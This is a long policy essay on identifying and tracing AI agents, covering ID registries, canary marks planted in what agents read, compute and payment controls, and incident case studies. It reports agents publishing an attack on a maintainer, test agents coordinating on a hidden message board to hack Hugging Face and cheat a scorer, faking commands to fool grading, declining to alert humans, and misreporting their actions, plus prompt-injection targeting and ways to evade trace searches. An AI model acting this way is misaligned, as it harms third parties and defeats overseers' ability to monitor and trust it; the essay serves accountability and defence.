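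ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that such tools are often the only way to investigate platforms at the scale they operate on. A registry could help by giving a tester's agent an ordinary pseudonym and keeping the tester's name in escrow. ProPublica's agent would then look like any other agent, but a site could still treat all agents differently from people, so testers would need an exemption from any duty to identify their software as an agent. The Knight Institute has proposed that Congress create a legal safe harbour for public-interest research that protects privacy.

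Identification can also threaten anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Someone who would once have printed leaflets may now ask an agent to write and post messages, and a duty to link every agent to a named person would remove their anonymity. Defenders of identification can answer that readers need to know only that an AI is writing, and California's bot law already takes this approach.

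A label helps whistleblowers less. Suppose a nurse asks an agent to organise evidence of billing fraud and send it to a reporter. The newspaper can accept the message without an ID, but the deployer's log may still contain the documents, the reporter's address and the time. If the hospital supplied the agent, its administrators may be able to read that log. The nurse would be safer using a model on her own computer or a deployer that keeps no logs, though a general duty to keep logs could rule out the second option. Both options would also appeal to swindlers, and a deployer that keeps no logs can't be sure of excluding them.

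### Small developers and open-source agents

Identification has fixed costs, which burden small developers more. If certifying an agent costs €20,000 a year, a company with a million users pays 2 cents per user, while a developer with 500 users pays €40. Legal threats also work better against small companies. EFF reports that in 2020 Facebook threatened the makers of Friendly, an alternative browser, under anti-hacking laws because the browser changed how Facebook looked to users.

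When someone downloads an open-source agent and runs it at home, there may be no deployer to issue an ID or vouch for the user. She could create a key and sign the agent's requests herself, but websites would have no reason to trust the key.

The non-profit service Let's Encrypt has issued website certificates free and automatically since 2015, so small sites can now afford encryption. A similar service could give small developers' agents free identifiers, but not a reputation, so websites that admit only agents from a short list of familiar companies would still exclude them. Websites could instead let unknown agents view public pages and make a few small purchases, then relax the limits as the agents build up a record.

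### What an attacker learns from an ID

Detailed IDs can help attackers choose their victims. Nguyen and Husain found that some models fall for prompt injections far more often than others. If agents' IDs named their models, the Harbour View's owner could show the planted instruction only to agents running vulnerable models. He could also pick agents with spending limits above $390. Everyone else, including most of the people and security software looking for attacks, would see an ordinary hotel page, so the trick might work for much longer.

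Web browsers have a similar weakness. They tell every site their name and version, and criminals have used this information to choose an attack that works on the visitor's browser.

Defenders can reply that hiding the model's name gives limited protection, because an attacker may be able to identify the model from its behaviour. IDs can also improve security, for instance by letting a deployer find and update every agent that runs a vulnerable version. But the deployer can do that without telling the Harbour View which version the agent runs. The public part of an ID could state only that the agent has the latest security updates, while investigators could still look up the model and version. Even that statement would help attackers a little, because they could first target the agents whose IDs lack it.

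## What can be done about agents that carry no ID?

Most agents in 2026 have no ID that an outsider could check, and operators with something to hide have less reason to get one. Agents lack IDs for different reasons, so a remedy that works on one kind may not work on another. Four kinds of agent without an ID might contact the Lakeside, the Chicago hotel.

| Agent | Why it has no ID | What can reach it |
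|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | Its honest operator never got one | Services that refuse agents without an ID; a search of the model company's logs |
| Hidden | Its operator doesn't want to be found | A log search; account records at platforms and banks |
| Self-hosted | Its user runs a downloaded model on her own computer | The platforms, banks and other services it uses |
| Ownerless | No person or company directs it | Whoever supplies its computing power and money |

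No AI company has a record of what a self-hosted agent's model read and wrote, whether the agent belongs to a hobbyist or a scammer. Such a record does exist when a hosting company runs a downloadable model for its customers.

Hadfield and colleagues raise the possibility that AIs without a human principal might try to run themselves on poorly monitored computers. It is easy to imagine a milder case now, in which someone starts an agent on a prepaid cloud account and forgets about it. The account still leads to a person, so a victim has someone to contact. If an agent had copied itself to machines that nobody was watching, tracing might identify the company that lost control of it, but stopping it would be more urgent.

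### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an 1,100-word post attacking him. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 February and lists the deployer as unknown.

Shambaugh's post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes how he used public data from GitHub, a code-sharing site, to reconstruct the agent's activity. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it didn't identify who ran it. He asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they liked, and to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting it on one of the agent's accounts. This test shows that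 someone controls the account without revealing who they are.

Someone came forward anonymously as the agent's operator. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh reports that the operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" with OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but did not explain why they left the agent running for six more days.

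Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it, and a 5% chance that a human had been posing as an AI. He couldn't be much more certain because he had no logs beyond the agent's activity on GitHub. He found some clues to the operator's location and background, but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

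The tracing therefore led only to an unnamed person who had chosen to come forward. A court order to GitHub or the model companies might have revealed more, since they normally keep account records, but few victims of an insulting blog post can afford to seek such an order.

### Marking what the agent reads

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Ruben Chocron and colleagues propose a quicker route to the operator's account. Suppose an unidentified agent keeps emailing the Lakeside with abusive demands for a refund. Chocron and colleagues would connect the hotel's evidence to the logs of the company that hosts the agent's model by planting something recognisable in what the agent reads:

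1. The hotel reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body writes a reply containing a mark, known as a *canary*. The simplest canary is a random reference code that appears nowhere else. The hotel sends the reply, and the body notes when the agent reads it.
3. The agent passes the reply to its model in order to answer it. The code is now in the model company's log, alongside an account.
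4. The body sends the code and a narrow time window to every participating model company.
5. Each company searches the sessions that were active in that window. If it finds a match, it can investigate, warn the customer, suspend the account or respond to a legal demand for the customer's details.

Nobody has to register the agent beforehand. If the agent does not accept messages, the authorised body can place marks where it expects the agent to go next, for example on the websites of hotels the agent has not yet contacted. If the body guesses wrong, it gets no evidence, but it does not accuse anyone.

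Exact codes worked very well against operators who were not trying to hide. In tests with conversations and a hacking agent, the search found every code that reached the model. Some codes never reach the model, because an agent's software may shorten a web page or wrongly transcribe a code spoken over the phone. In the web tests, the eight kinds of visible code that survived best each reached the model more than 60% of the time, even after another language model condensed the page.

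Chocron and colleagues also tested marks meant to survive rewording, which are based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a web page. Many callers are angry, so a single mark of this kind isn't enough to identify anyone. The authorised body therefore secretly picks a combination. With 30 possible marks for conversations, there are 142,506 ways to choose five. The model company then uses a small classifier to look for sessions that contain enough of the five.

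The tests covered three settings. The conversations came from a set of 200,000 that a language model had generated. The web pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The hacking agent attempted 15 security challenges built for the study. The table shows the results when nobody tried to evade the search.

| Setting | Marks needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
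|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

False matches are a bigger problem than misses. If 10,000 conversations were active in the time window, a 1.5% false-match rate would produce about 150 false matches alongside the real one. Using nine marks and requiring six of them cuts the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but finds only 79% of marked conversations.

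Another option is to send a second reply with different marks. If the errors were independent, only about two innocent accounts would match both times (10,000 × 0.015² ≈ 2), while the guilty account would do so 93% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a company whose agent handles complaints all day would keep matching marks typical of angry customers. The result is best treated as a list of accounts to investigate. A random code is much stronger evidence because it will almost never appear by chance.

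The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high. In the web and hacking tests, the marked sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more material. The error rate for hacking was measured on only 150 unmarked sessions.

The search should be affordable for a large company. Its cost depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the whole log. Searching for an exact code is easy to divide among many machines. Searching by meaning requires a classifier and short-term storage of the data it needs, but AI companies already run similar classifiers for safety.

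An operator who expects the search can weaken it. In tests with five marks, evasion reduced the share of marked conversations found to 19% in the worst case, though the share was still 71% for hacking and 94% for web pages. Evasion also tended to make the agents worse at their tasks. In separate runs with more marks, the hacking agent's success rate fell from 39% to 17%.

The method works only if the model company keeps logs and is willing to search them. It can't trace self-hosted agents or customers whose contracts rule out logging. It also identifies an account rather than a person, and the account may be in a false name.

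This method might well have worked on MJ Rathbun. The agent was reading and answering comments on GitHub, so Shambaugh's side could have put a code in one of them. The operator used several companies, so Shambaugh's side would have had to ask all of them, but one match would have been enough to find an account.

The same search could identify people who have done nothing wrong. A government could publish a page on a banned subject with a code in it, then ask model companies which users' agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues want companies to accept requests only from authorised bodies, record each request for audit, and review matches before acting. The search would take place inside the company, so the authorised body would not see unrelated sessions. These rules are sensible but offer little protection where the government decides which bodies are authorised.

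### Computers, money and web addresses

Even a self-hosted or ownerless agent needs a computer to run on, and usually needs money and accounts too. The companies that supply these can act without knowing who is behind the agent.

In their 2024 paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies look for large deployments of agents. Such deployments use a noticeable amount of computing power, which is often cheaper to rent than to buy the hardware for. A cloud company that finds one could ask the customer to prove that the agents have IDs or keep logs. This method would not detect a single agent running on a laptop, such as a self-hosted agent emailing a hotel.

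Hadfield and colleagues would require agents to show ID before renting AI chips. Arbel and colleagues propose that agents work through registered companies. If other agents did so, they think an escaped agent would have trouble buying computing power even without an ID requirement. A seller would prefer a customer it could sue, and a copied model can't do anything until somebody runs it. This argument assumes that the agent has to buy its computing power, which may not be true of an agent that can break into other people's machines.

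Payment systems are another place to stop an agent. Hadfield and colleagues worry that agents could accumulate wealth faster than regulators can react, whether on a criminal's instructions or eventually of their own accord. New payment protocols for agents mostly standardise how they pay and do little about this. Hadfield and colleagues discuss three kinds of control:

- compliance checks before an agent may make payments at all
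- limits on the kinds of transaction it can make
- procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents.

They also warn that if the rules are too strict, agents that can't use banks may turn to cryptocurrency. Anyone can open a crypto wallet without showing ID, nobody can reverse a mistaken payment, and there is little oversight. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) counted about 173,000 agents already registered on three blockchains by 13 May under ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents publicly. Only about 57% had a valid registration file, so many entries may be placeholders, and the count doesn't show how many agents handle money.

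Burdensome bank rules are more likely to push honest agents into cryptocurrency than rogue ones, which have reason to prefer it however lenient the banks are. An honest operator would switch only if the rules were too burdensome, and investigators would then lose sight of transactions they could otherwise have followed. This is an argument for light checks on small purchases and strict ones on large transfers. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money could also check who is behind an agent, but an agent that pays for its computing power directly in cryptocurrency would not need an exchange.

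Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. The training might still work in an agent that had escaped from its developer. It would not stop a criminal, who could give the instruction. Users can also remove such training from downloaded models. Arbel and colleagues cite a public version of one of OpenAI's open models from which users had removed most of the safeguards.

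Platforms and domain registrars, the companies that sell web addresses, can cut an agent off from its audience. A registrar has a customer's contact and payment details and can suspend an address used for fraud, which takes down the site even if the details are false. But many agents don't need their own address. MJ Rathbun ran its blog through GitHub, so GitHub was the company best placed to stop it. The Shamblog calls for platforms to have a duty to enforce rules on identifying agents and tracing their owners.

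All these controls would give a few companies a lot of power. Chan and colleagues warn that because a handful of cloud companies dominate the market, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. They suggest focusing on dangerous services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, and on business uses rather than personal ones.

### Does refusing unidentified agents make honest ones register?

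If hotels, shops and banks turned away agents without an ID, honest operators would have a reason to get one. Services could then be more suspicious of agents that still lacked one. This approach would need no new law, but its success would depend on how many services turned such agents away and how well they could recognise an agent.

An operator gains by registering if

r × d × V > C

where V is what it earns each year through agents, r is the share of those earnings that comes from services that refuse unidentified agents, d is the share of unidentified agents that those services recognise, and C is the yearly cost of the ID. Suppose the travel start-up earns €200,000 a year and an ID would cost €20,000.

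| Share of earnings at services that refuse | Unidentified agents recognised | Yearly loss without an ID | Is the ID worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | €20,000 | Breaks even |
| 50% | 14% | €14,000 | No |
| 50% | 60% | €60,000 | Yes |
| 90% | 14% | €25,000 | Yes, just |

The money is invented, but the 14% and 60% are close to measured detection rates. In *FP-Agent*, Wang and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and a group of people book flights, shop and post on a forum. Cloudflare's bot detection recognised one of the agents, while Wang and Vekaria's system recognised all seven by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that two detectors that sort visitors into humans and bots misclassified 39.1% and 34.5% of AI agents as humans. With a separate category for agents, the errors disappeared on the same benchmark.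 *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also reports perfect results on a test site, using a combination of request timing, technical details of the connection and behaviour on the page.

Detection is therefore better in the laboratory than in at least one widely used product. The gap may close as websites adopt the newer methods, but developers can also change how their agents behave, and some already make them look like ordinary visitors. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), six of 30 prominent agents presented themselves as the Chrome browser and connected from home or local internet addresses.

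Mistaking people for agents also does harm. Suppose a hotel's website has 2,000 human visitors and 100 unidentified agents a day. If the hotel uses a detector that catches 60% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people, it would turn away 60 agents and 20 people a day. The hotel may well decide that losing 20 customers is worse than admitting 60 agents. Chan and colleagues suggest asking for proof of a human identity only for high-risk actions. They warn that agents could generate fake documents or steal real ones, and that any test would have to keep working as agents improve.

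The argument also assumes that sites will admit an agent that has an ID, which Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows they may not. *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that Amazon's terms limited agents to the public parts of its site, so an agent that obeyed them could not shop from a customer's account. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray. If shops that ban all agents accounted for 15% of the start-up's earnings, identifying its agent could cost it as much as €30,000 a year on top of the price of the ID.

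A hotel that turns away agents without IDs loses bookings if its neighbours admit them, so services have a reason not to refuse these agents. Companies that act for many services at once, such as Cloudflare and the card networks, could overcome this problem, and so could a law. Besides mandatory registration, Arbel and colleagues suggest making businesses jointly liable for harm if they fail to check an agent's credentials. A milder version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues mention an incentive instead of a ban: courts and regulators could take the use of IDs or logs into account when deciding a user's liability.

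If refusal did work, a missing ID would be a useful warning but poor proof of bad intent. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents are malicious, 95% of the honest ones register and none of the malicious ones do. The unregistered group would contain 495 honest agents and 100 malicious ones, so about one in six would be malicious, compared with one in a hundred among all agents. A hotel that banned the whole group would mostly be turning away hobbyists and small firms. It could instead hold an unregistered agent's booking until a person confirmed it by phone, which would take an honest customer a few minutes. Some malicious agents would also carry stolen IDs, so the hotel could not relax its checks on registered agents.

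## What have incidents and field tests shown?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents carried no ID that Hugging Face could check. Both companies had good records and wanted to know what had happened, yet it took them nine days to connect the break-in to OpenAI.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and was running tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which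 evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. They often recognised that this was outside their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### From the first alert to a name

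OpenAI's technical report of August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give most of this sequence:

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an earlier message board; the test continues | |
| 5 July | A second alert; staff shut down the affected service | |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Staff detect the intrusion and lock the agents out |
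| 16 July | | Publishes a disclosure without knowing whose agents they were |
| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected | |
| 19 July | A third alert; staff begin stopping the tests | |
| 20 July | Reports stolen credentials to Hugging Face | Recognises two of them |
| 21 July | Publicly names its models as the source | |

OpenAI's monitoring worked at least partly. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a message board. On-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had taken over an internal service. They rebuilt the service, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand how much the agents were coordinating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes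 the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Hugging Face noticed the attack through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals. It could tell that the attacker was a system of AI agents but not which model they ran on, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI's enquiry on 17 July was about its own data. According to CTech, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people said the companies did not discuss the agent's role until around 20 July.

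The alert of 19 July came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. When it contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its evidence. The credentials happened to leave the same recognisable string in both companies' records, which the canaries proposed by Chocron and colleagues would do deliberately.

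OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is accurate about the alert, but readers could take it to mean that OpenAI had detected the break-in at Hugging Face by itself. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not realise its test was connected to the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials.

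### Who held the records

OpenAI had transcripts of what the agents did, including their reasoning, and a copy of the message board. Hugging Face had the logs of its own platform. While shutting out the agents, it also had the luck to recover some of their logs from another company's cloud service, which they had used as a base. Hugging Face rebuilt about 17,600 actions from these logs and matched them to its own records. If the agents had deleted their logs, Hugging Face would have had much less evidence.

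Hugging Face first tried to analyse the evidence with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of days. A victim without the hardware or staff to do this might have lost time.

The independent investigators depended on OpenAI for their evidence. They first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later found that this set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,300 transcripts, which it had chosen with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. Wijk and colleagues tested this larger set by picking 100 messages at random. They traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and another six to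 a particular agent or its script.

Although OpenAI was cooperating, the first selection left out most of the activity. An investigator who received a similar selection from a less cooperative company might never learn what was missing.

### What the investigators could not reconstruct

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. They checked this method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Some activity was missing because the agents' environments had restarted, and some transcripts ended too early. The investigators think they had a little over 90% of the message board activity. They could not explain why many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, suddenly stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July.

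At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained commands or results that agents had faked to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. The investigators found only fakes that were small and obvious tests, but they could have missed subtler ones. They found no case of an agent changing earlier entries in the main transcripts. Agents did edit log files they could access, but OpenAI recorded the main transcripts separately.

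The three investigators had far too much material to read in their six days at OpenAI's offices, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes, and an early search for deception missed the faked commands. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis, but they were not confident they would have caught any.

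The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own enquiry worked. OpenAI also set the dates and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The account of the missed alerts therefore comes from OpenAI, which had reasons to present itself well but admitted several embarrassing facts.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wants outside investigators to have the kind of access the US transport safety board has, required by law if companies refuse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports a milder request from METR, which wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent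 researchers.

### Names and orders on the message board

The agents chose their own names, and anyone could post on the board under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an action. Agents then began signing important messages with private keys and publishing the matching public keys. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board had 429 signed messages.

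These signatures could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent was authorized to give orders. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The episode also suggests that authentication can help agents coordinate an attack as well as legitimate work.

Authority on the board was informal. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, though no person had put it in charge. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents sometimes asked the group for permission. When one asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

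Across about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent alerted one. Companies can't count on agents built on models trained like these to report one another.

### Which measures would have helped?

The judgements below are the author's inferences from the published record. Neither company nor the investigators tested them.

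| Measure | Would it have prevented the break-in? | Would it have shortened the attack or the search for its source? | Would it have helped explain events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | Unlikely | Perhaps the search | Yes |
| Delegation limits | Possibly | Probably the attack | Somewhat |
| Monitoring, with a duty to stop | Quite possibly | Yes, both | Yes |
| Shared logs | No | The search, by several days | Yes |
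| Liability | Not by itself | No | A lawsuit might |

Agent IDs would have helped Hugging Face little, because the agents were using other people's credentials and had no reason to show their own. They would have been more useful inside OpenAI, where many agents had shared one credential for an internal service and separate IDs could have made it easier to see which agent had done what. But OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new research workloads in early July, and the break-in still happened.

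Delegation limits might have helped more if they had applied to the stolen credentials. Limits that OpenAI placed on its agents' own credentials would not have restricted what the agents could do with somebody else's. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, all of which allowed changes to the platform. Credentials that expired quickly or only allowed reading would have been less useful to the agents. Hugging Face's list of priorities includes short-lived credentials.

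Monitoring had the best chance of preventing the attack. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An alert would also have been useless if staff had responded as they did on 27 June. OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts may be the more important change. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

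Sharing logs could have limited what followed the attack, though the attack itself was already over. If the companies had compared evidence when they were in contact on 17 July, and Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's server, OpenAI might have stopped the tests that day. The tests were still running on 19 July, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. A standard way for victims to exchange such evidence with AI companies would be cheaper than registering every agent.

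The effect of liability is harder to assess. OpenAI was easy to sue and had plenty of money, yet its staff let the tests continue after the first alert. A larger expected penalty might have made them more cautious, but it could also make a company slower to admit that its agents were responsible.

### California's suit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The state didn't need an agent registry to identify the company, because OpenAI had named itself almost four months earlier. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted at the time that the incident would likely raise questions about liability and disclosure standards. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.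 Intent may matter less to California's claim, which is about whether OpenAI took enough care.

The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a registry of products might not have covered it. Registration would have to include agents under test to be useful in a case like this.

The suit leaves open whether registries are needed elsewhere, because OpenAI kept transcripts, recognised its own agents and came forward. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, came forward only anonymously, and a criminal would have no reason to come forward.

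### Agents of Chaos

Unlike the agents in the breach, which were supposed to have no contact with outsiders, the agents tested in *Agents of Chaos* had the job of dealing with people. Between 2 and 22 February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents that had email accounts, memory and access to Discord, and could run commands on a computer. Some researchers made ordinary requests, and others tried to cause trouble. The study describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents resisted.

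In one case, an attacker took over an agent by copying its owner's display name. In another, someone posing as an owner got an agent to spread a damaging accusation about a named person. Checking the sender's fixed user ID in every channel would probably have stopped the first attack, and requiring owners to sign their instructions could have stopped both.

Other failures came from unclear authority. Agents often obeyed people who were not their owners. One refused to reveal a social security number from an email, then forwarded the whole email, including the number. Another agreed to follow rules in an online document that an outsider could edit, so the outsider could change its instructions later. Delegation limits could help, but only if software enforced them.

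Agents can also give misleading reports of their own actions. In one case, an agent that had promised to keep a secret disabled its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the email provider's server. Comparing the report with the provider's records would have revealed this, whereas an ID or permission would not have. The agent had tried to do what it was asked, but its owner would still have been wrong to rely on its report.

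The study shows that these failures happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for interesting failures and chose which cases to describe, so eleven out of sixteen does not mean that agents fail 69% of the time. To calculate a rate, they would have had to count every attempt, including those in which nothing went wrong.

The figures from the Hugging Face breach don't give a failure rate for ordinary agents either. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, but most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never used the board. Those that did were unusual, because 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 22% of the test's tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to break into systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions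 and software that its customers use. Ordinary agents may therefore be much less likely to behave like this, although there are far more of them. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios, but a list of incidents doesn't show how often agents do this.

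## Can infrastructure make interacting agents safer than training alone?

One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Testing that agent alone would not have revealed this, and developers still train models mainly to interact with one user at a time. The case for infrastructure therefore depends heavily on harms that appear only when agents interact.

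### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, sorts these harms by the agents' incentives. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents can collude at other people's expense. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) notes that the report treats markets as a standard setting for collusion.

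*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, adds errors and attacks that spread from one agent to the next. It gives evidence for each of the main harms:

- **Collusion.** Pricing software can learn to keep prices high without instructions or any exchange of messages. After German petrol stations adopted such software, margins rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three competitors.
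- **Cascading failure.** One agent's mistake becomes another's input. In a chain of agents that planned, carried out and criticised a piece of work, a flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few of the earlier errors.
- **Conflict.** Agents bargain dishonestly or overuse something they share. In simulated fisheries and pastures, language models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.
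- **Infection.** A planted instruction makes each agent that reads it pass it on. Researchers counted 506 attempts to plant instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

Which remedies are available depends on who governs the agents. A company can inspect and stop all its own agents, and several companies can agree on rules for a shared marketplace. On the open internet, nobody has authority over every agent, so a remedy works only if enough people adopt it or a law compels them to.

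### Why agents that pass their tests can fail together

Suppose 5,000 travellers' agents each follow the sensible rule of booking the cheapest suitable hotel. When the Lakeside, the Chicago hotel from the earlier examples, cuts its price by a dollar, all 5,000 try to book it. The Lakeside raises its price in response, and they all switch to the next hotel, which does the same. No agent has made a mistake, and each would pass a test of finding the cheapest room. The problem arises because the agents all act at once and the hotels react to them.

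Shared blind spots cause a similar problem. Suppose three agents check an invoice, and each misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss an error only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they run on the same model and overlook the same things, the figure could be as high as 10%. Real models' errors do overlap. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More training might lower each agent's miss rate, but it would not make the mistakes independent.

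A company can test its own agents as a group, starting with a few in a closed environment and gradually adding more. Testing them with competitors' agents requires the competitors' cooperation, and on the open internet the company doesn't know which agents its own will meet. Some of the checking therefore has to happen while the agents are in use.

### Why punishment needs lasting names

Game theory shows what a lasting identity adds. Suppose a hotel's agent and a booking agent deal with each other repeatedly, and in each round either can keep to the agreement or cheat. Each earns R = 3 if both keep to it and P = 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns T = 5 and the other earns 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, cheating earns more whatever the other agent does.

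Repetition can change that. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other cheats, and then never cooperates with it again. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one point in the next round. It is lower if the agent is impatient or if there may be no next round. Cooperating forever is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R ÷ (1 − δ)

while cheating now and suffering the punishment afterwards is worth

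T + δP ÷ (1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P) = (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

A patient agent will therefore keep its word if there is at least an even chance of another deal.

Now let a cheat buy a new name at once for a cost c, and suppose everyone trusts newcomers. The cheat gains T − R, pays c, and then carries on as if nothing had happened. Cheating pays whenever

c < T − R = 2

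The discount factor δ no longer matters, because the agent doesn't lose future deals by cheating, however much it values them. If names are free, it can cheat in every round and earn 5 each time, against 3 for an honest agent. Raising the cost of a new name above 2 makes the punishment work again, provided δ is at least 0.5.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If people can change names cheaply, others have to treat newcomers with suspicion. Suppose established agents refuse to cooperate with any newcomer for two rounds, so that it earns 1 in each instead of 3. A cheat that comes back under a free name now loses 2 points in each of those rounds, and cheating stops paying when

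2δ + 2δ² ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.62

However, every honest newcomer suffers the same two bad rounds. This would be especially awkward for AI agents, because one like the engineer's sub-agent may exist for a single booking and never finish its probation. A short-lived agent's reputation therefore has to belong to something that lasts, such as its deployer or principal. Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees, and a trusted intermediary that gives each person only one pseudonym in a given community. A registry of pseudonyms could play much the same role as the intermediary for agents.

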